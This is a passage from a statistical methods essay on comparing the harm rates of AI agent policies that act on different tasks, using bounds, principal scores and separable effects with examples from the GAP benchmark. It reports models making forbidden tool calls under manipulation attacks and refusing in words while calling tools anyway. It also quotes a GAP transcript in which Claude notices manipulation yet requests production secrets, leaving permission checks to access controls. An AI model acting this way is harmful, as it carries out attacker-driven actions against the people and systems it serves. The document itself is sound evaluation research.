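According to *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020), the features that narrow the bounds most are those that predict whether a unit will be selected, which for a policy means whether it will act. In a special case, the width of the bounds is inversely proportional to the variance of the predicted probability of selection. Separating requests a policy almost always accepts from those it almost always declines therefore helps, because it nearly reveals which tasks the policies share. A feature doesn't help in this way if the acting rate is 50% in every category.

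The paper recommends using machine learning to choose features, based on how well they predict selection on data not used for fitting. An evaluator of agents could train a simple classifier to predict from the text of a request whether each policy acts, then test it on requests it has not seen. Fitting and testing on the same requests would make the bounds too narrow, because the classifier could fit noise in the sample. Dividing the tasks by hand into many tiny categories causes the same problem.

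Categories can also make monotonicity more believable. *Generalized Lee Bounds* allows selection to go in opposite directions for different groups, as long as it goes in a single direction within each group. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 requests, the 50 that only policy b accepted were all changes to foreign addresses, which a's prompt rules out. Then on domestic requests, b acts only where a would. If b harmed 14 of its 350 domestic customers, its harm rate on the shared requests is 4%. Anywhere from none to all of policy a's 40 harms could have occurred on those requests, so a's rate there is between 0 and 11.4%, and a minus b is between −4 and +7.4 percentage points. The sign is still unknown, but these bounds rest on a more credible assumption than the earlier bounds of −7.5 to +2.5.

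GAP's tables give safe rates for each field of work but not acting rates, so readers cannot apply this method to them. Evaluators could easily publish acting rates and harms by category, and readers would often learn more from these than from extra decimal places in the overall rates.

Even narrow bounds can combine the effect of which action a policy chooses with the effect of how carefully it carries out that action. Kroft, Mourifié and Vayalinkal (2024), in *Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds With Multilayered Sample Selection*, point out a similar problem in job training, which may affect which firm a person works for as well as whether they work. Lee's bounds then cover a total effect, which combines the effect of training on wages within firms with differences in pay between firms. Similarly, if one AI policy corrects the address on a single order while another changes the customer's default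 address, a difference in harm on shared tasks could come from the kind of change they chose rather than from how carefully they made it. An evaluator who wants to separate these effects should record the kind of action each policy takes as well as whether it acts.

### Adding a margin for chance

The calculations so far treat the observed rates as exact. With a limited number of tasks, both bounds are estimates and have standard errors. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes an interval from Imbens and Manski (2004) that allows for this. For 95% confidence it runs from

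lower bound − 1.645 × its standard error

to

upper bound + 1.645 × its standard error.

An ordinary 95% interval uses 1.96 because an estimate can be too high or too low. When the bounds are far apart, the true effect can be close to only one of them, so only an error in one direction could exclude it from the interval, and 1.645 is enough. If the bounds almost coincide, this reasoning fails and 1.96 is the safer choice. According to the textbook, the bounds should also be well away from −1 and 1.

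Its worked example is a trial for patients with severe lung injuries, in which doctors set ventilators to deliver either smaller or traditional volumes of air. The outcome was whether patients could breathe without assistance by day 28, which is undefined for those who died. About 75% of patients survived with smaller volumes and 65% with traditional ones. Under monotonicity, the bounds on the effect among always-survivors are −17.6 and −1.9 points. With the margin for chance, the interval runs from −26.7 to +3.9, so the effect could be in either direction.

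For Claude and GPT-5.2 on the GAP benchmark, the same method widens the bounds of −24 and +9 to an interval of about −29 to +18, assuming each model's 756 interactions under the neutral prompt were independent. Those interactions came from only 42 scenarios, so they were not independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger. An evaluator who has the individual runs can resample whole scenarios, as with tasks from the same template, recalculate the bounds for each resample, and use the standard deviation of each bound as its standard error.

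More runs would shrink these margins of error but not the 33-point gap between the bounds, so the money would be better spent running both policies on the same few hundred tasks.

### Logs in which users chose the model

Trimming corrects for one kind of selection, the policy's decision to act. Usage logs also involve an earlier one, because users decide which model receives each request.

Suppose the shop offers two copies of policy B under different names. Each does harm on 2.5% of routine requests and 50% of delicate ones, and neither ever declines. One copy receives 80 routine and 20 delicate requests, 12 of which end in harm. Customers with difficult problems prefer the other copy, so it receives 40 routine and 60 delicate requests, 31 of which end in harm. Both copies have an acting rate of 100%, so there are no surplus actions to discard. The lower and upper bounds are therefore both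 19 points, which a reader might take for an unusually precise result even though the copies are identical.

Comparing routine and delicate requests separately would solve the problem here, but logs rarely contain everything that influenced a user's choice. In one example from Jin and Syrgkanis's *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), how well a developer knows the code may affect both which coding assistant they use and whether its patch works. In another, readers who like concise prose pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries more generously.

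They show that an evaluator can recover each model's average score by combining two other sources. One is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, which shows how people score a given output when they did not choose the model. The other is a replay of each model on stored requests, which shows what outputs it would produce. A model's value on a request x is then

Σ_m Pr(the model produces m on x) × (average experimental score of m on x),

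where the sum covers the possible outputs m. The original logs are not needed to make the comparison valid, though they can reduce the error in estimating the scores. The experiments tend to be small because assigning models at random disrupts people's work.

Many agents do not meet the method's conditions. The replayed outputs must resemble ones that the experiment has scored, and the user must influence the output only through the stored request. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore limit the method to single-round exchanges. The shop's address agent waits for the customer's confirmation, so a replay would need the customer's reply to a message they never received.

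When a system responds in one step, replaying stored requests also shows which ones each policy would act on. The evaluator can then list the requests that both would act on, no longer has to assume monotonicity, and needs the experiment only to judge the harm. When an agent converses over several rounds, a live trial with random assignment at least provides totals from comparable requests, and the trimming bounds apply to these totals.

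## Adding assumptions to narrow the bounds

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on the GAP benchmark, the trimming bounds ran from −24 to +9 points, which is too wide to show which model is more careful when both call a tool. To get a narrower range or a single number, an evaluator has to assume something the totals don't show.

Under monotonicity, the harm rate of the less active policy, a, on the shared tasks equals its harm per action, r_a. The only unknown is m_b, the harm rate of the more active policy, b, on the same tasks. Subtracting one policy's harm per action from the other's amounts to assuming that m_b equals b's harm per action, r_b. Information about the tasks can often give a better estimate of m_b.

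### Weighting by the principal score

*Principal ignorability* is the assumption that, among tasks with the same measured features, b does harm equally often whether or not a would also act. If it holds, the evaluator can estimate m_b by giving more weight to b's actions on the kinds of task that a tends to accept. The weight comes from *principal scores*, which Ding and Lu, in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, define as the probability of each principal stratum given the features. Here it is the estimated chance that a would also act on a task with features x that b accepts:

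e(x) = p_a(x) / p_b(x),

where p_a(x) and p_b(x) are the acting rates on tasks with those features. Then

m_b = Σ e(x_i) Y_i / Σ e(x_i),

where both sums cover the tasks b acted on and Y_i is 1 if b did harm.

For example, the online shop's policy D accepted 20 of the 80 routine requests and all 20 delicate ones, while policy B accepted everything. Each of B's routine actions therefore gets a weight of 0.25 and each delicate action a weight of 1. B did harm on 2 routine and 10 delicate requests, so m_b is 10.5/40, or 26.3%. D's rate is 20%, so D is safer by an estimated 6.3 points. The true gap is 5 points, because neither of B's routine harms fell on a request that D accepted. If nobody had graded the requests as routine or delicate, every action would have the same weight, and the method would give the same misleading result as harm per action, with D worse by 8 points.

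Ding and Lu suggest checking the weights by comparing averages of a feature instead of harm. For example, the weighted average account age over B's actions should match the plain average over D's. If it doesn't, the evaluator needs a better model of when each policy acts. Because the weights don't depend on the harm results, the evaluator can settle them before seeing any harms, which prevents choosing weights that favour a preferred policy.

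The check covers only recorded features. In simulations with 500 people, Ding and Lu hid one feature that affected both the stratum and the outcome. When its influence was strong, the estimates were biased. The 95% intervals also missed the true value too often for continuous outcomes, but not for yes-or-no outcomes.

An evaluator can also use the same assumption by predicting b's harm rate from the features and averaging the predictions over the tasks a accepted. With two categories, this gives the same 26.3%, since half of the requests D accepted were routine (2.5% harm by B) and half were delicate (50%). With many features, the two methods rely on different statistical models, either of which could be wrong. *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects under principal ignorability* (Jiang, Yang and Ding, 2020) combines three models, which predict the policy assigned, whether it acts,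 and how often its actions do harm. In large samples, the estimate approaches the right answer if any two of the three are correct. An evaluator who assigned the policies at random already knows the assignment probabilities, so only one of the other two models has to be correct. *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability* (Zhang, Doss and Huling, 2026) develops similar methods for effects that vary with the features, which could show whether D's advantage depends on the age of the account.

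These refinements protect against a wrong model but not against a failure of principal ignorability, an assumption that the data cannot confirm, as Jiang and colleagues warn. *GEEPERs* (2022) describes weighting as very easy to implement but calls the assumption behind it "strong and restrictive".

### Matching similar tasks

When both policies run on every task, each task is its own perfect match. In a live trial, where each request goes to only one policy, the evaluator can look for the next best thing. For every request that a acted on, the method of Zehavi and Nevo finds a similar request that b acted on. With M matched pairs, the both-act effect is then

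(1/M) × Σ_j (Y_j(a) − Y_j(b)),

where Y_j(a) and Y_j(b) are the results for the two requests in pair j. The method still needs monotonicity and principal ignorability, as well as the individual runs and their features.

Deciding which requests count as similar is hard. Exact matches are rare when there are many features, and matching on the principal score alone can pair very different requests that a is equally likely to accept. Zehavi and Nevo compromise by matching on the most important features, but only between requests whose principal scores are close. They also let one of b's actions match several of a's, which helps when good matches are scarce. They warn that the standard resampling method for margins of error is not valid when matches are reused this way.

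Matching requests by similar wording is risky. The two tasks in each *AgentAbstain* pair differ in a single detail, so a program that compared their text could easily match a safe request with its dangerous counterpart.

### Why refusal and harm share causes

Whether policy a would accept a request has no effect on what policy b does with it. If the two are related, something about the request must influence both. *In defense of MAR over latent ignorability (or latent MAR)* (Nguyen, 2024) makes the same point with causal diagrams. Unmeasured common causes can still link a person's principal stratum to the outcome, so Nguyen urges caution with assumptions that condition on the stratum.

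Common causes of refusal and harm are especially likely with AI agents, because developers train models to refuse requests that look dangerous, which often are dangerous. When a request comes from an unfamiliar device, policy a is more likely to decline it and policy b is more likely to send a parcel to a thief. An evaluator who records the device can adjust for it. But if the warning sign is an odd turn of phrase that nobody recorded, principal ignorability fails.

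GAP records the field of work, the type of attack, and whether the request names a tool. The field helps predict when Claude acts. The published rates imply that, under the neutral prompt, infrastructure supplied a sixth of the attack interactions but at least about a third of those in which Claude called a tool. The field may not capture the wording that matters, though, because the same vocabulary can accompany both refusals and harmful calls. Legal requests mention privilege and confidentiality, which Cartagena and Teixeira found reliably triggers refusals in words. Yet even with the prompt that tells models to check authorization, models refused in words but attempted a forbidden call in 219 interactions, 108 of them in the legal field.

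### A feature that predicts acting but not harm

Wang and colleagues avoid assuming principal ignorability by looking for a *substitution variable*, a feature that predicts a patient's survival type but is unrelated to the outcome within each type. For two policies, the variable must predict whether b's action is on a shared task, but it must be unrelated to b's harm rate both within the shared tasks and within the tasks only b accepts. This approach still requires monotonicity.

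Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests through its app and 1,000 through web chat. Policy b accepts all of them, and policy a accepts 800 from the app and 400 from web chat. If b does harm on 8% of app requests and 14% of web chat requests, and o_b is its harm rate on the tasks only it accepts, then

0.8 m_b + 0.2 o_b = 8%

0.4 m_b + 0.6 o_b = 14%.

The solution is m_b = 5% and o_b = 20%. If a's harm per action is 6%, then a is slightly more harmful than b on the shared requests, even though a looks much safer when compared with b's harm per action of 11%.

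A small direct effect of the channel on harm could reverse this result. If web chat itself adds 2 points to b's harm rate, perhaps because customers there type addresses less carefully, b's rate on the shared requests is 6.7% instead of 5%, and a is the safer policy. The method is even more sensitive to such an effect when a's acting rate differs less between the channels.

A feature may violate the assumption even if it has no direct effect on harm. If policy a accepts more app requests because it tolerates more warning signs there, its shared app requests will be riskier than its shared web chat requests, so the harm rate within the shared group will differ between the channels.

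With three or more channels, the evaluator can test whether one pair of harm rates fits all the equations. If no pair does, at least one assumption is wrong. Wang and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption, which lets the feature affect the outcome as long as the effect is the same size in each relevant group and under both treatments. The shop could then estimate the effect of web chat from a's results, since a acts only on shared requests, and subtract it from b's results.

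Variables that predict whether a policy acts but are unrelated to harm are hard to find in existing benchmarks. In GAP, half the requests name the tool to use and half describe only the goal. Naming the tool had no significant effect on Claude's safe rate, so it may not predict whether Claude acts. For GPT-5.2, naming the tool raised the rate of forbidden calls by 21 to 29 points in three fields and lowered it by 19 points in employment, so it is probably related to harm.

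### How wrong the assumption would have to be

Instead of defending principal ignorability, an evaluator can calculate how badly it would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Let ρ be b's harm rate on both-act tasks divided by its rate on the tasks that only b accepts. Ding and Lu and Zehavi and Nevo use the inverse of this ratio. Under monotonicity, a share w = p_a/p_b of b's actions fall on shared tasks, so

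r_b = w m_b + (1 − w) m_b / ρ,

and therefore

m_b = ρ r_b / (wρ + 1 − w).

For the GAP totals under the neutral prompt, let a be Claude (acting rate 26%, harm per action 76%) and b be GPT-5.2 (78% and 89%), so w is one-third. The results below are calculated here and are not in the benchmark's paper:

| ρ | GPT-5.2's harm rate where both act | GPT-5.2's harm rate where only it acts | Both-act effect, Claude minus GPT-5.2 |
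|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 67% | 100% | +9 points |
| 0.8 | 76% | 95% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 83% | 92% | −7 |
| 1 | 89% | 89% | −13 |
| 1.1 | 95% | 86% | −19 |
| 1.2 | 100% | 84% | −24 |

The first and last rows are the trimming bounds, and the row with ρ = 1 assumes principal ignorability without using any features. Setting m_b equal to r_a gives the *tipping point*, the value at which the two models are equally harmful:

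ρ = r_a (1 − w) / (r_b − w r_a) = 0.76 × 0.667 / (0.89 − 0.253) = 0.80.

GPT-5.2's harm rate is so high that ρ cannot go below 0.67, so a ratio of 0.8 is a larger departure from 1 than it may sound. At the tipping point, GPT-5.2 would act harmlessly in 24% of the shared interactions but only about 4.5% of the others, a more than fivefold difference.

Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, express the tipping point as the strength of an unmeasured feature. Let R₁ be how many times more common the feature is in one stratum than in the other, and R₂ how many times higher the harm rate is with the feature than without it. The feature can make the harm rates in the two strata differ by a factor of at most

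R₁R₂ / (R₁ + R₂ − 1).

Reaching the tipping point requires a factor of 1/0.8, or about 1.26. If R₁ and R₂ are equal, each must be at least 1.8. A feature with a much weaker link to either acting or harm could not erase Claude's advantage alone. The paper's full bounds apply the same limit to harmless outcomes too, which would raise the required factor from 1.26 to 5.3. This restriction is much stronger because, when both harm rates are high, a small ratio between them can correspond to a large ratio between the harmless rates. Readers therefore need to know which version an evaluator used.

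### Choosing a plausible range

Background knowledge may at least suggest whether ρ is above or below 1. In a study of reminders to doctors about flu shots, Ding and Lu considered it reasonable to assume that patients who would get the shot with or without a reminder were the weakest, which put their ratio on one side of 1. One might similarly argue that Claude avoids the most blatant attacks and that GPT-5.2 does the most harm on those. If so, ρ is below 1 and Claude's true advantage is less than 13 points.

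The evidence for this is mixed. Cartagena and Teixeira examined 254 interactions in which Claude attempted a forbidden call. A keyword program labelled 222 of them as cases where Claude had identified the attack in its reasoning before going ahead. Recognising an attack therefore did not always stop Claude, although nobody has measured how reliable the program's labels are. The tool-encouraging prompt raised Claude's acting rate from 26% to 34% without changing its harm per action of 76%. This suggests that the additional interactions in which it acted were not much riskier, at least for Claude.

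Hyojung Han's paired results for the Korean model give one observed value of ρ. The version before safety training gave stereotyped answers to 93.4% of the questions both versions answered and 82.4% of those only it answered. The shared tasks were therefore more harmful, with ρ = 1.13, and this departure from ρ = 1 was enough to eliminate the entire 6.8-point difference in harm per action. The value comes from two versions of one model, so it is a weak guide to Claude and GPT-5.2, but it shows that assuming ρ = 1 can be seriously misleading.

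The best evidence is a small sample of the same kind of task, with both models run on every task. Suppose the sample has 300 independent tasks. If monotonicity holds and the models act at their published rates, both would act on about 78 tasks and only GPT-5.2 would act on about 156. If GPT-5.2's harm rate were 89% in each group, the 95% interval for ρ would run from about 0.91 to 1.10. The both-act effect would then lie between −19 and −7 points, before allowing for chance errors in the original totals. With only 60 tasks, the interval for ρ would be roughly 0.81 to 1.24, which covers most of the possible range.

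### If monotonicity also fails

So far, the analysis has assumed that GPT-5.2 would call a tool in every interaction where Claude does. Let v be the share of Claude's actions for which this is false. The share of GPT-5.2's actions on shared tasks is then w = p_a(1 − v)/p_b, and Claude's harm rate on shared tasks may differ from its harm per action. If h is Claude's harm rate on the tasks only it accepts, its rate on the shared tasks is

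m_a = (r_a − v h) / (1 − v).

With v at 10%, the both-act effect in points is:

| ρ | v = 0 | v = 10%, Claude-only actions all harmful | v = 10%, Claude-only actions all harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −2 | +9 |
| 0.9 | −7 | −9 | +2 |
| 1 | −13 | −16 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −19 | −22 | −11 |

Even with ρ at 1, Claude's advantage could disappear once v reaches about 15%, if nearly all of Claude's actions on the extra tasks were harmless. At higher values of v, a smaller share of them would need to be harmless. GPT-5.2 declined 22% of interactions, so v would be 22% if the two models' decisions to act were unrelated. The advantage would then disappear if about 70% of Claude's actions on the extra tasks were harmless.

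Clinical researchers vary similar quantities. *Causal Vaccine Effects on Post-infection Outcomes in the Naturally Infected* (2026) combines the size of the violation with a ratio of outcomes between strata. Barnatchez and colleagues vary both the average rate of violations and how much that rate differs between kinds of patient. Such a difference would matter here if, for example, GPT-5.2 were the stricter model only in infrastructure.

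Such an analysis sometimes leaves the conclusion unchanged. Ding and Lu studied a trial of two drug combinations in 674 patients with advanced prostate cancer, where each treatment might have saved some patients whom the other would not. For every 100 patients whom only the more successful treatment would save, they allowed for up to 22 whom only the other would save. Across that range, the estimated effect on survivors' quality of life changed little, and its interval always included zero. However, applying their formula to the trial's survival rates of 49.6% and 38.9% gives a limit of about 78 per 100, so they tested only part of the possible range. The analysis also assumed principal ignorability.

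### What to ask for before believing a single number

A reader should expect an evaluator who reports a single both-act effect without paired runs to provide:

- the bounds that need no assumption about ρ, both with and without monotonicity
- the task features used, with confirmation that someone recorded them before the runs, and a check that the weighted or matched tasks resemble the tasks a accepted
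- an argument that no important warning sign is missing from those features or, for a substitution variable, that it has no link to harm within each stratum
- the tipping point for ρ, and the reasons for thinking that the true value is on one side of it
- the result for several values of v
- a paired check on at least a sample of tasks, if both policies are still available to run.

The estimate of −13 points for Claude and GPT-5.2 does not meet this standard. It uses no task features, and its sign depends on values of ρ and v that the paper does not report.

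## Making both policies act

The both-act effect is hard to estimate because each policy chooses which tasks to act on. An evaluator can sometimes remove that choice by making both policies act on every task. Statisticians call the resulting comparison a *controlled direct effect*. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines it as the average difference between two treatments when the researcher fixes the intermediate variable at a chosen value. Here the intermediate variable is acting, so the effect is the hypothetical comparison introduced earlier, the average over all tasks of

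Y_i(a, act) − Y_i(b, act),

where Y_i(a, act) is 1 if policy a does harm on task i when made to act.

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the idea to the same 1986 paper in which Robins proposed studying always-survivors. An evaluator who can actually set the action needs neither monotonicity nor principal ignorability. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that the definition also avoids assumptions about parallel worlds.

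The online shop's policies B and C show how the result can differ from the both-act effect. B acted on all 100 requests and C on only the 80 routine ones. Suppose the evaluator now makes C act on the 20 delicate requests too, in a test, and it does harm on six of them:

| | Routine (80) | Delicate (20) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's harms | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| C's harms when made to act | 4 | 6 | 10 |

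B is safer by 2.5 percentage points on the 80 requests that both policies choose to accept, but C is safer by 2 percentage points when both must act on every request. The second result is the relevant one for deciding whether to switch off refusals.

The controlled direct effect averages over all four principal strata, including tasks that neither policy would accept. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, both policies acted on 350. At least one policy declined each of the other 650, and both declined 150 of those. The average therefore depends mostly on actions that at least one policy would not take in use.

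Actions a policy is forced to take can be much worse than the ones it chooses. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. One prompt set a 50% confidence threshold and allowed only an answer or "I abstain". With this prompt, the released version of OLMo 3 7B abstained on 483 of 500 questions. When told never to abstain, it answered only 32% of those 483 correctly. When the 12 versions chose to answer under the first prompt, they were right 82% of the time on average.

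*Conditional separable effects*, by Stensrud, Robins and colleagues, argues that it is unclear how anyone could use a cancer drug's effect on quality of life "had we eliminated death". This objection is weaker for AI agents, because an operator can remove the option to decline. *Semiparametric Localized Principal Stratification Analysis with Continuous Strata* (2024) describes principal stratification as the more reasonable approach when nobody can intervene on the intermediate variable.

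### Setting the action in practice

Some developer interfaces have a setting that requires a tool call. An evaluator can use it in a sandbox, a simulated environment where no change reaches a real customer. The evaluator can also write tasks in which every permitted answer is an action, such as choosing which of two warehouses should send a parcel.

An agent that is required to call a tool may still look up a record and stop, or make a call and then refuse, as Claude 3 Opus often did in AgentHarm. The evaluator should therefore count how often each policy took the kind of action under study.

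Requiring a choice may also change which choice a model makes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews conflicting evidence. One team found that models' answers to multiple-choice surveys became nearly random once it corrected for the order and labels of the options. Another found that cultural patterns grew stronger without fixed options, and a third found similar answers with and without them.

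Some responses will still contain no choice. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked models to recommend one course of action in everyday situations, because most otherwise tended to say that both options were possible. A judge model still could not identify a choice in 4% of responses, and the researchers left those out. This brings back a small version of the original selection problem, though it matters little if models fail to choose equally often on the same questions.

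### Encouragement is not assignment

*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers can set an intermediate variable directly and vary it alongside the treatment. In the second, they can't set it, so they randomly assign an encouragement and see how people respond. A system prompt that urges a model to use its tools is an encouragement, and the model may ignore it or do the opposite.

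DeepSeek V3.2 did the opposite under the GAP benchmark's tool-encouraging prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira report these results for it on the attack scenarios:

| | Neutral prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions without a tool call | 7% | 35% |
| Average tool calls per interaction | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Safe, all interactions | 21% | 50% |
| Safe, given at least one call | 14% | 22% |

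DeepSeek's overall safe rate more than doubled under a prompt meant to increase tool use. Most of the gain came from interactions without any call, which are safe by definition. If its safe rate given a call had stayed at 14%, the extra interactions without a call would still have produced about 24 of the 29 points of improvement, as calculated here from the published rates. The safe rate given a call rose from 14% to 22%, but this is hard to interpret because the two prompts led DeepSeek to use tools in different interactions. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why DeepSeek used tools in fewer interactions under this prompt, while the other five models made more calls.

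An encouragement to act can also change how a policy acts. The GAP prompt includes the instruction to "use all available tools", which could lead to extra calls after a model has started acting. On the benchmark's legitimate control requests, the share of interactions with a forbidden call rose from 1.8% with the neutral prompt to 7.7% with this one. It is therefore probably wrong to assume that the prompt affects harm only through the decision to act.

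Encouragement comes close to assignment only if nearly every task leads to an action. Suppose a policy acts on a share p of tasks under the encouragement and does harm on a share h. If making it act on the rest would not change what it does on the tasks it already accepts, its harm rate when made to act on everything lies between

h and h + (1 − p).

For GPT-5.2 under the tool-encouraging prompt, this gives a narrow range, 84% to 86%, because the model called a tool in 98% of interactions. The range is 50% to 85% for DeepSeek and 26% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. From these ranges, also calculated here, we can tell almost exactly what GPT-5.2 would do if it had to call a tool, but very little about what Claude would do.

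### Assigning response length

Hyojung Han faced a similar problem with a different post-treatment variable, response length. After a Korean model was trained to write briefly and plainly, the rate at which it gave required financial warnings fell by about 22 percentage points. On a separate set of prompts, the training also cut the median response from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han wanted to know whether the shorter responses explained the drop in warnings.

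*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* first compared the versions statistically, adjusting for response length. The adjustment reversed the sign of the difference, making the briefly trained version appear better at giving warnings. Han rejected this result as an over-correction because the training had changed the lengths. The trained version normally gave short responses, but the original rarely did and may have done so only for unusual questions.

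Han then assigned the length instead. A system prompt asked each version for responses of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, on the same 192 questions. The table gives the trained version's rate of warnings minus the original's, in percentage points, according to the two programs that searched for the warnings:

| Assigned length | Loose program | Strict program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 |
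| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 |

The 95% intervals for the gap all include zero at the two shorter lengths but not at the two longer ones, where a gap of 3 to 5 points remains. Han concludes that length is enough to reproduce most of the original gap, but does not conclude that the training caused the gap through length. As with Han's other results on financial warnings, no one can confirm from the logs which version produced which answers.

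Responses do not always match the requested length. When asked for 800 characters, the original version wrote a median of 1,062, while a version trained to give the warnings wrote 620. Han therefore reports results by requested length, an approach that trial statisticians call *intention to treat*. Each version received every question at every target length, so the groups remain comparable. Grouping responses by actual length would again make each version's behavior determine which of its answers were compared.

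An evaluator who instructs agents to act can report harm over all tasks given with that instruction, including those an agent still declined. This measures what each policy does under the instruction, which may differ from what it would do if it could not decline.

### Choosing which answers to release

When a system only answers questions, an evaluator can fix the answers in advance and vary only the decision to release them. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. The model wrote one answer to each of 2,000 trivia questions. Different *selectors* then estimated how likely each answer was to be correct and released those above a threshold. One selector used the original model's judgment of its answer, and another came from further training on 8,000 graded answers.

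Because the candidate answers are fixed, a grader can score an answer even if a selector withholds it. When two selectors both answer a question, they release the same answer, so their both-act effect is exactly zero. Any difference in their error rates comes from which answers they release, which is what a comparison of selectors should measure.

Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train the model to decide by itself whether to answer or abstain. This changes both the model's answers and its decisions about when to answer. One trained variant answered 27.6% of questions and got 22.1% of those wrong, while another answered 46.3% and got 31.0% of those wrong. The second variant's error rate may be higher because it wrote worse answers or because it attempted harder questions. On a score that rewards correct answers and penalizes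 errors, the 99% interval for the difference between the two variants includes zero.

On a second set of questions, the trained selector scored better than the original, but both scored worse than a system that never answered. The clean comparison between the selectors therefore does not show that either would be useful elsewhere.

### Comparing policies at equal coverage

In research on selective answering, *coverage* is the share of questions a system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of its answers that are wrong. Coverage corresponds to the acting rate, and selective risk corresponds to harm per action.

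An evaluator draws a *risk–coverage curve* by sorting a system's answers from most to least confident and calculating the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20%, and so on. The curve plots the error rate against these percentages, which are called coverage. If the confidence scores are informative, the error rate tends to rise as coverage increases.

A system can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. Terven and colleagues adjusted the original selector's scores to match how often its answers were correct. This cut its average coverage, the share of questions it answered, from 71.0% to 20.2% and its error rate from 35.7% to 23.0%. The adjustment did not change the order in which the selector ranked the answers, so its error rate at any given coverage stayed the same.

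Comparing two systems at the same coverage removes this advantage. The results for the two selectors at two confidence thresholds were:

| Threshold | Selector | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Original | 40.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.65 | Trained | 40.9% | 16.2% |
| 0.85 | Original | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.85 | Trained | 20.9% | 11.3% |

The 40.9% is calculated here from the trained selector's average coverage. At the higher threshold, the original selector's perfect result is based on only two released answers. At the lower threshold, both selectors released about 40% of the answers, and the trained one made fewer errors.

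Even at nearly equal coverage, the two selectors released answers to different questions. At the lower threshold, the original selector released 804 answers with about 185 errors, and the trained selector released about 818 with about 133 errors. Both selected from identical candidate answers, so the whole improvement came from the difference in which questions were answered.

That result is fair for selectors, which only choose. But when two agents write their own answers or make their own changes, a gap at equal coverage could come from the choice of tasks, the quality of the work, or both. For example, Han's original and briefly trained versions answered nearly equal numbers of ambiguous questions, but not all the same ones.

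Many agents also have no setting that lets an evaluator control their coverage, and telling a model how confident it must be to answer may not control it either. Moon found that when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered the average abstention rate, by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Adding the line that offered this reply had a much larger effect, raising abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%.

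Moon could set coverage from outside the model by releasing an answer only if the model's estimated probability of being correct met a threshold. A threshold of 50% released 46% of answers, of which 71% were right. When the models decided for themselves under the "I abstain" prompt, they released only 7%, of which 82% were right. That advantage in accuracy disappeared when Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage and on the same answers. The external method was then slightly more accurate, but every interval for the difference included zero.

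### Separating the decision from the action

The same approach can work for agents if one component, the *gate*, decides whether to accept a task and another, the *executor*, carries it out. An evaluator can put one policy's gate in front of the other's executor and measure how much harm each combination does.

Stensrud and colleagues developed this idea for medicine under the name *separable effects*. Their example is a chemotherapy that slows a cancer but also causes diarrhoea and mouth ulcers. Researchers might imagine a modified drug that contains only the component that slows the cancer. A four-group trial could then give patients that component, the component that causes the side effects, both, or neither. Comparing survivors whose treatments differ only in the side-effect component would show how the side effects change quality of life.

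For AI policies, let Y_i(g, e) be 1 if harm follows on task i with the gate from policy g and the executor from policy e. The *conditional separable effect* of using a's executor instead of b's is

E[Y_i(g, a) − Y_i(g, b) | gate g accepts task i].

The evaluator can observe this group directly, since it contains every task the chosen gate accepts. If B and C had separate gates and executors, the earlier harm counts would give:

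| | B's executor | C's executor | B minus C, per accepted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's gate (accepts 100) | 12 harms | 10 harms | +2 points |
| C's gate (accepts 80) | 2 harms | 4 harms | −2.5 points |

B's gate accepts everything, so the first row gives the controlled direct effect. The second row gives the both-act effect, because B accepts every request that C does. The table also suggests that putting B's executor behind C's gate would improve the system, since this combination accepts as many requests as C does now but causes two harms instead of four.

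The second row is also close to what Pearl calls a *natural direct effect*, in which the intermediate variable keeps the value it would have had under one of the treatments. He notes that a trial would have to test the same patients twice to measure this effect directly. An evaluator can test the same requests twice by recording which ones C accepts and then running both executors on them.

The comparison depends on several assumptions, most of which the evaluator can test:

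- Policy a's gate and executor, put back together, must behave like the original policy a, and the same must hold for b. The evaluator can run the original policies alongside the four combinations to check.
- The executor must not affect the gate's decision. If the same gate accepts different shares of tasks with different executors, this assumption is false. It would fail if the gate used information that the executor had looked up, or if the executor could decline a task later.
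- For the effect to isolate the executor's work completely, the gate must affect harm only by accepting or declining. It would violate this by passing the executor a plan or a warning.

Even if all three hold, the effect equals the both-act effect only under monotonicity, with the stricter policy's gate in place.

Drug trials show how such a separation can fail. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), a placebo separates a drug's chemical effect from the effect of believing one has received it. But if the drug has noticeable side effects, patients may guess which treatment they received, and then the trial no longer separates the two effects cleanly.

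An executor might likewise become less careful if it knows that a gate has already checked the request. In one GAP transcript, Claude noticed an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help, but then requested four production secrets. It explained that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". A policy that reasons this way could do more harm behind another policy's gate than it does alone.

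If researchers can't run the mixed combinations, they can still estimate the effect from ordinary runs of the two policies, but they need stronger assumptions. Roughly, they must have recorded everything that influences both acceptance and harm, and each kind of accepted task must occur under both policies. These assumptions resemble principal ignorability, but a later experiment with the mixed combinations could refute them.

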